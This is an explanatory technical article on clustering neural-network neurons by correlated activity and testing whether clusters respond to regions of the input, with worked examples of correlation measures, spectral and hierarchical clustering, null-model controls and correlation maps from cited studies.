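# Clustering neurons by correlated activity and testing whether the clusters respond to particular regions of the input

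## Neurons, correlation and selectivity

Clustering neurons by correlated activity is a method for studying a trained neural network. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records each neuron's activity (the number it computes), and uses a clustering algorithm to group neurons whose activity rises and falls together. The researcher can then draw a picture of the input for each group, with light and dark areas marking the places that the group's activity follows. Some of these pictures look meaningful. For example, one group may seem to follow the left half of an image and another the right half. But the method always produces a picture, and sometimes a picture looks meaningful for no interesting reason. Most of the difficulty is in recognizing these cases. The core experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used small networks and image classifiers, far smaller than today's largest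 systems.

### A small network

The usual small example is a network that classifies handwritten digits. Each image in the MNIST dataset shows one digit in 28 by 28 grey-scale pixels, so it is a list of 784 brightness values. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) trained MNIST networks with four layers of 256 neurons between the pixels and the ten outputs, one per digit. These networks classified about 98% of the test images correctly.

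A neuron is one unit of a layer. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The number a neuron computes for a given input is its activation, and "pre-ReLU" refers to the value before the ReLU is applied. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. Nobody chooses what each neuron detects, so this has to be investigated after training.

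A neuron with two binary inputs, both weights equal to 1, and a bias of −1 is active only when both inputs are on. In that case the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the activation is 1. If only one input is on, the sum is 0. If neither is, the sum is −1, and the ReLU turns it into 0. Hod and colleagues use neurons of this kind to show that a network can add two digits. The pre-ReLU value carries more information than the final activation because it distinguishes one input being on from none, which both give a final activation of 0. Hod and colleagues therefore compute their correlations from pre-ReLU activations.

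A convolutional network, the common design for images, slides a small filter across the image and computes a number at every position. The resulting grid of numbers is a channel, and here each channel counts as one neuron. Getting a single activation requires summarising the grid, and practice varies. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, average over the grid, while Hod and colleagues add up the absolute values. Both methods discard most of the information about where in the image the filter found something. In today's large language and vision models, a neuron is usually one coordinate of the intermediate layer in a block called the multilayer perceptron, and it has a separate activation for each word-piece or image patch. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity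 with Scale*.

### Two measures of correlation

We need a number to describe how closely two neurons' activations rise and fall together. The table gives invented pre-ReLU activations of two neurons, A and B, for five images.

| Image | A | B | Rank of A | Rank of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

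The Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line. To compute it, one subtracts each neuron's mean from its values, multiplies the two deviations for each image, and adds up the products. Dividing this sum by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations keeps the result between −1 and 1. Both means here are zero, so the values are already deviations. The products are 8, 3, 0, −1 and 20, which add up to 30. The squares add up to 10 for A and 130 for B, so the correlation is 30 / √(10 × 130), or about 0.83.

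The Spearman correlation is the same calculation done on ranks. It measures how monotonic the relation is, meaning how consistently B moves in one direction as A goes up, by whatever amount. A and B put the five images in the same order, so their ranks are identical and their Spearman correlation is exactly 1. If B went down every time A went up, it would be −1.

Hod and colleagues prefer Spearman because networks are nonlinear, so there is no reason to expect a linear relationship between two neurons. That seems right, but Spearman gives less weight to rare, strong activations. Image 5, where B is strongly active, contributes 20 of the 30 points in the Pearson sum, but it ranks only one step above the next image. For a neuron that is silent on most images and very active on a few, Spearman will mostly reflect the order of the low-activity images. Dravid and colleagues use Pearson when they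 match neurons across different large models.

The ReLU also affects the correlation. Applying it to the values in the table turns A into 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and B into 0, 0, 0, 0, 10. Several images now share a rank, so the Spearman correlation drops from 1 to about 0.79. The neurons are the same, but their activations are read after the ReLU instead of before it.

### Selectivity for a class, a feature or a region

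A neuron is selective if it responds to some inputs much more than to others. "Some inputs" can mean quite different things.

Class selectivity measures how much more active a neuron is for one class than for the others. Morcos and colleagues compute the neuron's mean activation for each class. Their index is the difference between the highest of these means and the mean over all the other classes, divided by the sum of the two. A neuron that averages 3 on images of sevens and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the neuron's average is the same for every class and 1 if it is active for only one class. They point out that a neuron with a little information about every class gets a low score, so a low score doesn't mean that the neuron is uninformative.

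Different selectivity indices can disagree. The index in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) uses only the images that activate a neuron most, up to 100 of them. It is (N − M) / (N − 1), where N is the number of images and M is the number of classes needed to account for a fixed share of the activation on those images. One class gives 1, and 12 classes out of 100 images give about 0.89. If a neuron is moderately active on everything and slightly more active on ladybirds, its top 100 images may all be ladybirds. It would then score 1 on this index but near 0 on the index of Morcos and colleagues.

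Feature selectivity is selectivity for a property of the content, such as a colour, an edge or a texture, which may occur in many classes. To measure colour selectivity, Rafegas and colleagues average a neuron's top images, weighting each image by how strongly it activates the neuron. They then measure the angle between the main direction of colour variation in that average and the black-to-white axis, and divide it by 90 degrees to get a score from 0 to 1. If the top images vary widely in colour, their average is greyish and the score is low. One of their examples, a neuron in the fourth convolutional layer that responds to red mushrooms, shows that a neuron can be selective for both a feature and a kind of object.

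Region selectivity means responding to one part of the input and little to the rest. A region is defined by its position in the input, regardless of content. In an image, it is a set of pixel positions, such as the left half. In a table where each input is a row, it is a set of columns, such as the blood tests in a table of patients. In a time series, it is a stretch of time steps, such as the last hour of a day's recording, or the readings of one sensor among several. Region selectivity is most useful when a position means roughly the same thing from one input to the next. This is true of table columns by design and nearly true of images of centred digits, but not of holiday photographs, where the same object can appear anywhere in the frame.

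A neuron can be selective for a region of the input without being selective for any class. Hod and colleagues trained some of their networks on images of two digits side by side, with the last digit of their sum as the label. In this task, a neuron that depends only on the left digit is completely region-selective. But if the ten digits are equally common on the right, every left digit leads to every label equally often, so the neuron's average activation is the same for all ten labels and its class selectivity is zero. A search based on a class selectivity index would miss this neuron.

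### Why study groups

One could look for region-selective neurons one at a time, and people have examined single neurons in great detail. There are two main reasons to look at groups as well.

Many neurons don't respond to any one thing. A network that has to represent more independent concepts than it has neurons can't reserve a separate neuron for each, so concepts are spread over several neurons and neurons take part in several concepts. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) describes this, which is called superposition, in a study of networks for tabular data. Superposition doesn't affect all neurons equally. Dravid and colleagues studied neurons whose activation patterns recur in independently trained models, using language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. The number of recurring neurons grows roughly as the total number of neurons raised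 to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons has three to five times as many recurring ones. The recurring neurons become more selective as models grow, while the rest, which make up a growing share, stay mixed. The measures of selectivity are proxies, and Dravid and colleagues ask readers to treat them as showing relative trends. If the trend is roughly right, a method that works only on cleanly selective neurons covers a smaller share of a network as networks grow.

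The second reason is redundancy. Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one by one and found that the class-selective ones did not matter more to the network's performance. The Spearman correlation between selectivity and the damage from removal was 0.095 in the MNIST network and −0.428 in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Selective neurons may be unimportant, or other neurons may carry the same information, so that removing a selective neuron does little harm. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that redundancy can make single-neuron removals misleading, and cites experiments in which removing many neurons cumulatively suggested, unlike the single removals, that selectivity helps. These results all concern class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues say they did not measure selectivity for features, and they did not study regions of the input.

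Clustering neurons does not remove superposition. Standard clustering puts each neuron in exactly one group, but a neuron that takes part in several concepts arguably belongs in several. Sparse autoencoders, a popular alternative, avoid this by training a second network to split the activations into more selective components, which takes considerable computing. Clustering takes little computing and produces a manageable number of groups to examine. Hod and colleagues present it as a way of screening a network for groups that deserve closer study.

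### Controls and null models

When a group of neurons appears to respond to one part of the input, how can we tell that this isn't an artifact of the method?

A general way to test for a claimed structure is to run the same method on a case where the structure is absent and compare the results. This case is called a control. A null model is the rule that generates controls, and it describes the results to expect if there were nothing to find.

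In the table above, A and B ranked five images identically. Five images have 120 possible orders, so two unrelated neurons will agree perfectly about once in 120 times. A layer of 256 neurons contains 32,640 pairs, so if every neuron ordered the images at random, we would expect about 272 pairs with a Spearman correlation of exactly 1. Finding that many would therefore not be evidence that any of the neurons are related. With thousands of images, perfect agreement almost never happens by chance. But neurons in one layer read the same pixels, and neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so even neurons with random weights will show real correlations. This makes a null model that treats neurons as independent too easy to reject.

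The best-known warning comes from brain imaging. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the usual analysis, they found regions of its brain that predicted the emotional content. They had run many tests without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect in a language model with entirely random weights. An uncorrected analysis of the model's activations on 300 film reviews still finds components that correlate with whether a review is positive. A standard correction should remove those findings. It is harder to catch results that are well above chance but no better than those from a randomised network. Correcting for the number of tests won't detect them, so researchers have to run the same analysis on a randomised network and compare the results.

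When Dravid and colleagues ran their matching procedure on untrained networks, it returned very few recurring neurons, and the number did not grow systematically with model size. Their growth law is therefore not a by-product of having more neurons to choose from.

The choice of control determines what is being tested. Comparing a cluster with an untrained network of the same design tests whether training made a difference. Hod and colleagues use random sets of neurons from the same trained network, which tests whether it matters that these particular neurons are grouped together. A cluster can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if training made every neuron in a layer respond to the left half of the image, any cluster in that layer would differ from the untrained network but not from a random set of neurons in the same layer.

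## How neurons are grouped by correlated activity

Grouping neurons takes two steps. The researcher first turns the network into a graph with one node per neuron and an edge between any two related neurons, weighted by the strength of their relation. An algorithm then divides the nodes into clusters so that strongly related neurons mostly end up together. Hod and colleagues work this way, and most alternatives differ from theirs in only one of the two steps.

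### From activations to a graph

Hod and colleagues run the trained network on a validation set held out from training and record every neuron's pre-ReLU activation on every input. They compute the Spearman correlation between each pair of neurons and use its square as the weight of the edge between them. Squaring keeps the weights nonnegative, as their clustering algorithm requires.

The table gives invented correlations for four neurons.

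| Pair | Spearman correlation | Edge (squared) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| C and D | −0.9 | 0.81 |
| A and C, B and C | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| A and D, B and D | −0.3 | 0.09 |

Suppose that among four neurons, A and B have a correlation of 0.9, C and D have a correlation of -0.9, and the other four pairs have correlations of magnitude 0.3. C and D are as closely related as A and B, but one goes up when the other goes down. Squaring the correlations gives these two pairs edge weights of 0.81 and the other four pairs 0.09, so the large edges are nine times the small ones instead of three times. A large layer can have thousands of weakly correlated pairs, and squaring helps keep their small edges from outweighing the few large ones.

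### Cutting the graph

A good clustering should cut only weak edges. However, the cut with the smallest total weight often splits off one poorly connected neuron and leaves the rest together. The normalised cut, or n-cut, avoids this by taking the size of each cluster into account.

The degree of a neuron is the sum of its edges. The volume of a cluster, vol(X), is the sum of its neurons' degrees, and W(X, rest) is the sum of the edges that leave the cluster. For k clusters,

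n-cut = ½ × [W(X₁, rest) / vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest) / vol(Xₖ)].

Each neuron in the example has degree 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.99. Putting A with B and C with D cuts four edges of weight 0.09, for a total of 0.36. Both clusters have volume 1.98, so the n-cut is ½ × (0.36 / 1.98 + 0.36 / 1.98), or about 0.18. Separating A from the other three gives ½ × (0.99 / 0.99 + 0.99 / 2.97), or about 0.67. Putting A with C and B with D gives an n-cut of about 0.91.

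There are only seven ways to divide four neurons into two clusters, so one can try them all. With 256 neurons there are about 10⁷⁶, and nobody knows a fast way to find the best one. Spectral clustering instead solves an easier version of the problem, in which each neuron gets a number rather than a cluster. It starts from the graph Laplacian, L = D − W, where W is the matrix of edges and D has the degrees on its diagonal:

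| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| B | −0.81 | 0.99 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| C | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| D | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.81 | 0.99 |

The algorithm solves Lu = λDu, where each eigenvector u contains one number per neuron and λ is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue equals a fraction. The numerator is the sum, over all edges, of the edge's weight times the squared difference between its two neurons' numbers. The denominator is the sum, over all neurons, of the neuron's degree times its squared number. An eigenvalue is therefore small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers.

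The first eigenvector here is (1, 1, 1, 1), with λ = 0. It has the same value for every neuron, so it doesn't separate them. The second is (1, 1, −1, −1). Multiplying the first row of L by this eigenvector gives 0.99 − 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.36, and dividing by A's degree of 0.99 gives λ ≈ 0.36. The other rows give the same λ. The last two eigenvectors, (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), separate strongly connected neurons, and their eigenvalues are much higher, at about 1.82.

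To form k clusters, the algorithm keeps the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and uses each neuron's entries in them as its coordinates. For k = 2, A and B both lie at (1, 1), while C and D lie at (1, −1). The algorithm then groups the points with k-means, a standard procedure that picks k starting centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Here it groups A with B and C with D.

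The neurons in this example separate unusually cleanly. Suppose we add a fifth neuron, E, whose correlation with each of the others is 0.4 in size. The second eigenvector becomes (1, 1, −1, −1, 0), so E lies exactly halfway between the two groups. The n-cut is about 0.26 whichever group E joins. K-means still assigns E to one of them, and which one depends on where the centres started. A neuron that takes part in two unrelated computations could easily fall between groups in the same way.

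### What each choice costs

Squaring the correlation discards its sign, which is reasonable if the aim is to find neurons that depend on the same thing. A neuron whose activity rises when the left half of an image is bright and one whose activity falls both depend on the left half. But the two may have opposite effects on the next layer, which the clusters alone don't show.

Other researchers keep the sign of the correlation. In *Convergent Learning*, an early use of spectral clustering on neuron correlations, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) keep an edge only if the correlation is above a positive threshold, which was 0.2 in one analysis. In the four-neuron example, this threshold would leave D with no edges and C connected only to A and B. Li and colleagues trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights and clustered the neurons of two copies together,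 to see whether groups in one network had counterparts in the other. One cluster contains four neurons from the first network and three from the second, all of which respond to green objects. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), a study of how language models process rare words, uses a clustering score that treats positive and negative edges separately.

Spearman correlation still misses relations that aren't monotonic. If one neuron is active for both very dark and very bright images and another becomes more active as brightness increases, their Spearman correlation can be near zero even though the second neuron's activation determines the first's. This may not matter much for closely related neurons. Li and colleagues matched neurons across two networks by Pearson correlation and again by mutual information, which detects any statistical dependence. Seven of the eight best matches in the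 first layer stayed the same.

For convolutional networks, Hod and colleagues add up the absolute values in each channel's grid to get its L1 norm, which loses the sign a second time. A channel with values 3, −1, 2 and 0 has a norm of 6, and so does one with −3, 1, −2 and 0, although the ReLU would output quite different values for the two. Li and colleagues instead treat every position in every image as a separate observation. Two channels then correlate only if they tend to be active at the same positions, so channels that detect different parts of one object may look unrelated.

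Researchers must also choose the number of clusters, k. Hod and colleagues use k = 16 for their smaller networks and k = 32 for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They report that using 8 or 12 clusters mostly leads to the same conclusions in one of the smaller networks. K-means produces k clusters whether or not the neurons form k natural groups. Li and colleagues suggest choosing k by looking for a sudden jump in the eigenvalues. In the four-neuron example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.36, 1.82 and 1.82. The jump comes after the second, so this method gives k = 2. The eigenvalues of a real network may rise gradually, with no clear jump. Li and colleagues used 40 clusters for the first layer and 100 for each of the next four. Some clusters were much larger than others, so they split the large ones again.

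Hod and colleagues cluster the whole network at once and also cluster each layer separately. A network-wide cluster can include neurons from several layers. Because layers at different depths tend to represent different things, the researchers divide each such cluster into subclusters, one per layer, and analyse those. For layer-wise clustering, they use only the edges between a layer and its neighbours, and set the number of clusters to match the number that network-wide clustering produced in that layer. Otherwise, a difference between the two results might come only from the number of clusters.

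### Edges from weights

Hod and colleagues also build graphs from the network's weights, without recording any activations. The strength of the edge between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight that connects them. For two convolutional channels, it is the sum of the absolute values in the part of the filter that links them. If the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers, they multiply the weights by the same factor.

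A weight graph has fewer edges than a correlation graph can have. The MNIST network has 1,818 nodes, counting the pixels and the outputs, and about 400,000 weights connect them, while a correlation graph can have an edge for every pair, or about 1.65 million. A weight graph has no edges between neurons in the same layer, so these neurons are grouped by their shared connections to neurons in other layers. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) compares neurons in one layer more directly, using the cosine similarity of their incoming weights, which measures whether two lists of weights have the same proportions, whatever their overall size. The remaining steps are nearly the same as before, with k-means on four eigenvectors.

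An edge based on correlation can be strong where an edge based on weights is weak, and vice versa. Two neurons that take input from different pixels have no incoming weights in common, but their activity will correlate if those pixels tend to be bright together in the data. That correlation might disappear on other images, while the weights would stay the same. A large weight produces a strong weight-based edge even if the neuron it comes from is almost never active.

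### Trees of clusters

Hierarchical clustering starts with every neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. The result is a tree, which the researcher cuts at some distance to get the clusters. Measuring how close clusters are requires turning each correlation r into a distance, usually 1 − r or 1 − |r|. With average linkage, the distance between two clusters is the average distance over all pairs of neurons with one from each cluster.

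For the four neurons above, 1 − r puts A and B at distance 0.1, C at 0.7 from both, and D at 1.9 from C. A and B merge first, C joins them at 0.7, and D joins last at 1.5. With 1 − |r|, C and D are as close as A and B. Both pairs form at 0.1 and then merge with each other at 0.7. The clusters depend on both the distance and the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Clusters with 1 − r | Clusters with 1 − \|r\| |
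|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A; B; C; D | A; B; C; D |
| 0.5 | A and B; C; D | A and B; C and D |
| 1.0 | A, B and C; D | all four together |
| 1.6 | all four together | all four together |

A tree is useful for neurons like E because it doesn't have to force them into one of the pairs. With 1 − |r| as the distance, E is 0.6 from every other neuron, so a cut-off of 0.5 leaves it in a cluster of its own. But the algorithm never undoes a merge, so a poor early merge affects everything above it in the tree. Li and colleagues raise this concern about their own use of the method, which they applied to a matrix of how well neurons in one network predict those in another.

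*FlowGenesis* (2026) clusters neurons by average linkage, using 1 − r as the distance, where r is the Pearson correlation between two neurons' activity, and allows at most five clusters. It then recomputes the correlations on a second set of examples to see whether the clusters persist. This helps detect chance correlations, but it won't catch a correlation that comes from the dataset as a whole, because both sets of examples share it.

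### Whether the algorithm matters

Many studies choose clusters by maximising a score called modularity, or Q. Each cluster contributes the share of the total edge weight that lies inside it, minus the share expected if edges depended only on the neurons' degrees. This expected share is the square of the cluster's share of the total degree, and Q is the sum of the contributions. In the four-neuron example, the edge between A and B makes up 0.81 / 1.98, or about 41%, of the total weight. The pair has half the total degree, so the expected share is 25% and the pair contributes about 0.16. C and D contribute the same amount, so Q is about 0.32. A single cluster of all four neurons would score 0. Maximising Q therefore determines the number of clusters, k, so researchers don't have to choose it.

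*Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) shows that maximising modularity on a correlation matrix is approximately equivalent to k-means, once one has removed the part of each node's activity that follows the overall average. If two methods this similar agree, their agreement may be weak evidence that the clusters are real.

*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares six algorithms for clustering neurons in the Qwen2.5 language models. The algorithms group neurons by how strongly they are active on different texts, and divide the texts into matching groups. The score is higher when neurons are highly active on the texts of their own group, and lower when the groups are very uneven. In the model with 3 billion parameters and five groups, spectral co-clustering,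 which groups neurons and texts jointly, scored 34.6, compared with 28.0 for k-means, 16.1 for a hierarchical method and 0.0 for ordinary spectral clustering. With 20 groups, co-clustering scored 0.1, the lowest of all, so none of the standard algorithms was best throughout.

Yu and colleagues' own algorithm got the highest scores, but this isn't very informative, because the algorithm works by increasing that score and can start from the k-means result. They also ran some of the slower algorithms on 10,000 averages of similar neurons instead of on individual neurons. They did not test spectral clustering on a graph of correlations, so I would not conclude from these results that it does badly there.

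### Similar inputs or similar effects

The choice of similarity measure seems to matter more. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) test two upstream measures, which compare how neurons respond to inputs, and two downstream measures, which compare how neurons affect the network's outputs. They average each measure over many inputs and ignore the sign of the result.

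| Family | Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Covariance | How two neurons' activations vary together across inputs |
| Upstream | Input sensitivity | How each neuron's activation changes when each pixel changes slightly |
| Downstream | Output sensitivity | How the network's outputs change when each neuron's activation changes slightly |
| Downstream | Loss Hessian | How much one neuron's effect on the network's error depends on the other neuron's activation |

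Each measure also has a version that removes differences in overall scale, making eight measures in total. For covariance, this version is the absolute Pearson correlation, so clustering by correlated activity belongs to the upstream family.

Lange and colleagues trained more than 300 fully connected networks on MNIST and clustered the neurons in each hidden layer by maximising modularity. Most of the networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. In the first experiment, they trained nine of these networks at each of 30 regularisation settings and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. Regularisation techniques keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Two of the techniques they used penalise large weights, and the third, dropout, switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. They repeated the analysis on networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons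 and on networks with five hidden layers of 64.

Dropout increased modularity more than either weight penalty did, especially with the upstream measures, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to reduce modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of clusters hardly changed, so they concluded that the neurons within each cluster had become near-copies of one another, perhaps because a copy can replace a neuron that dropout has switched off. Dropout's effect on modularity was much weaker in the wider networks and, for upstream measures, stronger in the deeper ones. A high modularity score can therefore come from redundancy, even when the clusters do not perform different functions. Even the untrained networks split into a similar number of clusters, usually between two and six, which Lange and colleagues attribute to the MNIST data.

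They also expected all eight measures to give similar clusters, but upstream and downstream clusterings of the same layer had little in common. Within each family the clusters mostly agreed, although with little regularisation even the upstream measures disagreed with one another. The two families may have differed because a layer has several equally good clusterings and the algorithm happened to find different ones. To check this, they found clusters with one measure and computed their modularity under another. The modularity scores showed the same division between the families.

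The two families agreed slightly more in trained networks than in untrained ones. Lange and colleagues think that larger networks and more structured tasks might bring them closer still. Classifying single digits may not have natural parts for a network to divide among its neurons, so it may have been a poor task for finding agreement. The wider and deeper networks showed the same split, though.

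Different measures of similarity can group the same neurons differently, which makes it hard to call any cluster "the" module for some job. In the network that adds two digits, two neurons might both respond to the left digit, while one raises the score for the label 3 and the other raises the score for the label 8. A correlation measure would group them together, but a measure based on their downstream effects might separate them. Correlation is the right measure for finding which part of the input a group responds to, but it doesn't show whether the group's neurons contribute to the same result.

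*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) clusters the same network once by its weights and once by the correlations between its neurons' activations, then measures how well the two clusterings agree. It uses the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of neurons that both clusterings group together or both separate, and corrects for chance. Identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

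In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead group neurons by their influence on the output. For each of ten million texts, they estimate how much each neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B influences the predicted next word. They connect two neurons when both are among the most influential on the same texts unusually often. Their clustering algorithm has a setting for how fine the groups should be. No single value suits every mechanism, so they run it at six values and keep all the resulting groups. A neuron can therefore belong to more than one group.

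## How a cluster is mapped onto the input

To find out which part of the input a cluster responds to, a researcher can draw a correlation map for each of its neurons. Each pixel's value in the map is the correlation between that pixel's brightness in the input and the neuron's activation. Averaging these maps gives one map for the cluster. *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, preprint 2018, published 2019) introduced this method. Hod and colleagues later adapted it to their images of paired digits, using Spearman correlation instead of Pearson.

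### From correlations to feature vectors

Watanabe runs the data through a trained network and records every input, every hidden neuron's activation, and every output. The method then computes the Pearson correlation across all examples between each neuron and each input, and between each neuron and each output. The outputs used are the network's own, not the correct labels.

The neuron's feature vector lists all its input correlations and then all its output correlations. For 14 by 14 pixel images of ten digits, it has 196 + 10 = 206 entries. The first 196 form the map, and the last ten show which digits' outputs tend to be higher when the neuron is active. Watanabe gives all the entries equal weight, so the pixels usually count for much more than the outputs when the method compares two neurons.

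The calculation needs only recorded values, so it is feasible for larger networks too. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) applies a similar calculation to every activation in a trained chess network, whose inputs describe which piece is on each square. It uses the covariance, which averages the products of the deviations without the division that keeps a correlation between −1 and 1. A rarely occupied square will therefore have a low covariance even if the activation closely follows whether the square is occupied.

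### Aligning the signs

Suppose two neurons follow the left side of an image equally closely but in opposite directions. Their maps are exact opposites, so averaging them gives a blank map. Watanabe treats two neurons as having the same role if their feature vectors are equal or exactly opposite. This is reasonable because the next layer can reverse a neuron's effect by giving it a negative weight.

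Sign alignment flips some of the vectors before averaging. It compares vectors by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a neuron.
2. Add up the cosines between its vector and every other vector.
3. If the sum is negative, multiply the neuron's vector by −1.
4. Repeat with another neuron.

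Suppose three maps, P, Q and R, have cosines of −0.3 between P and Q, −0.3 between P and R, and 0.3 between Q and R. P's cosines add up to −0.6, so the algorithm flips P. All three cosines are now 0.3. Each map's cosines add up to 0.6, so the algorithm makes no more flips. If the maps have equal lengths, their average is now about 1.4 times as long as before. Alignment can therefore make a group look more coherent, whether or not its neurons are related.

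Each flip raises the total of all the pairwise cosines, so the procedure can't loop forever. It can't always remove every negative cosine, though. If all three cosines start at −0.3, flipping P makes two of them positive but leaves the cosine between Q and R at −0.3. The sums for Q and R are then 0, and the algorithm stops.

Watanabe aligns the whole set of neurons before clustering it, picking neurons at random 5,000 times. Hod and colleagues cluster first, then go through the neurons of each subcluster in order, 20 times. In both versions the overall sign is arbitrary, because flipping the sign of every vector changes none of the cosines. Only the agreement between signs matters, so a feature vector that is positive for both the left side and the digit 0 describes the same role as one that is negative for both.

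### Ward's method

Watanabe clusters the aligned vectors with Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering that differs from average linkage in how it chooses which clusters to merge. The error of a cluster is the sum of the squared distances between its vectors and their average, the centroid. Ward's method always merges the pair that increases the total error least. For clusters A and B, the increase is

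ΔESS = [|A| × |B| / (|A| + |B|)] × ‖centroid of A − centroid of B‖²,

where ESS stands for error sum of squares and |A| is the number of neurons in A.

As a small example, take three neurons and only two inputs, one on the left and one on the right.

| Neuron | Correlation with left input | Correlation with right input |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| G | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| H | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Merging F and G increases the within-cluster sum of squares by ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. Merging F and H would increase it by 0.425, and merging G and H would increase it by 0.305, so F and G merge first. The new cluster's map is their centroid, (0.7, 0.1). Adding H then increases the sum by ⅔ × (0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.48.

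The factor in front penalizes merging large clusters. It is ½ for two single neurons and 5 for two clusters of ten neurons each, so the penalty for merging the large clusters is ten times as large at the same distance between centroids.

The centroid of all three neurons is (0.5, 0.3), which suggests a cluster that follows both inputs, mainly the left, but none of the three neurons does this. When a cluster mixes neurons with different roles, its map can show a role that none of them has, so the individual maps are worth checking too.

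### Digits

For the first study, Watanabe trained a network on MNIST with 500 images of each digit, after trimming the margins and shrinking the images to 14 by 14 pixels. Ward's method gives a result for every possible number of clusters, and Watanabe drew the maps for 4, 8 and 16. With four clusters, the maps looked like this:

| Cluster | Pixels it follows | Outputs it follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black pixels in the shape of a 6, white pixels in the shape of a 7 | Positive for 6, negative for 7 |
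| 2 | Negative in the shape of a 9, positive elsewhere | Positive for 2 and 6, negative for 0, 4 and 9 |
| 3 | Black pixels in the left part of the image | Positive for 0, 4 and 6, negative for 3 and 7 |
| 4 | An area shaped like a 0 | Larger for 0 than for the other digits |

Going down the tree splits these clusters into smaller ones, which don't always have new roles. Cluster 2 divides into three, one of which still responds to the 9-shaped area but is mainly associated with the digit 2. When that cluster divides in two, one part keeps almost the same role, while the other has only weak correlations with the outputs, all below 0.2 in size.

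Cluster 3 looks the most like a region-selective group, but its map is also consistent with neurons that separate certain digits without responding to the left part of the image. Handwritten 0s and 6s have ink on the left, where 3s and 7s have little, so any neuron that helps to tell these digits apart will probably correlate with the left side, even if it responds to a stroke somewhere else. With single digits, it is hard to tell the two explanations apart because the position of the ink depends so much on the class.

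### Food prices

The second study used consumer price indices for taro, radish and carrot in Japan. The network received 36 months of prices and predicted all three for the next month. Here a map is a chart with a row for each vegetable and a column for each month.

With three clusters, all had similar correlations with the outputs: positive for all three vegetables, lowest for radish and highest for carrot. Watanabe could therefore distinguish them mainly by the input months they correlated with. One correlated most with prices one month, one year, two years and three years earlier. Another correlated most with prices 8, 20 and 32 months earlier, which are also a year apart, but its correlations were all below 0.3 in size. The last had little seasonal pattern and correlated about equally with almost all the months.

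Smaller clusters were more specialised. One that mainly predicted radish prices correlated positively with prices about 6, 18 and 30 months earlier and negatively with prices 1, 12, 24 and 36 months earlier.

Seasonal maps seem to make sense for vegetables, but some of the yearly pattern may come from the prices, which are probably seasonal, and not from what the neurons respond to. If the price of taro 12 months ago resembles its price 24 and 36 months ago, a neuron that responds to only one of these prices will correlate with all three.

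### Earlier methods without signs

Watanabe developed correlation maps to show the direction of each input's relationship to a group, because three earlier papers had described only its strength.

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, group neurons by their connections. They replace each weight with 1 if its absolute value exceeds a threshold and with 0 otherwise. A statistical model then puts neurons in the same community, their word for a cluster, if they tend to connect to the same neurons in the layers before and after. When they trained a network on data from three independent sources merged into one dataset, the method recovered the three parts. It still recovered them almost correctly after they added up to seven links between the sources. However, finding out what a community does requires tracing its connections back to the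 inputs, and the result changes with the threshold.

The next method measures the effect of an input directly. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, replace one input by its average in every example and record how much a community's activations change. For a single neuron, the effect is

√[average of (o − z)²],

where o is the original activation and z is the activation after the replacement. For a community, they add up the squared changes of all its neurons before taking the root.

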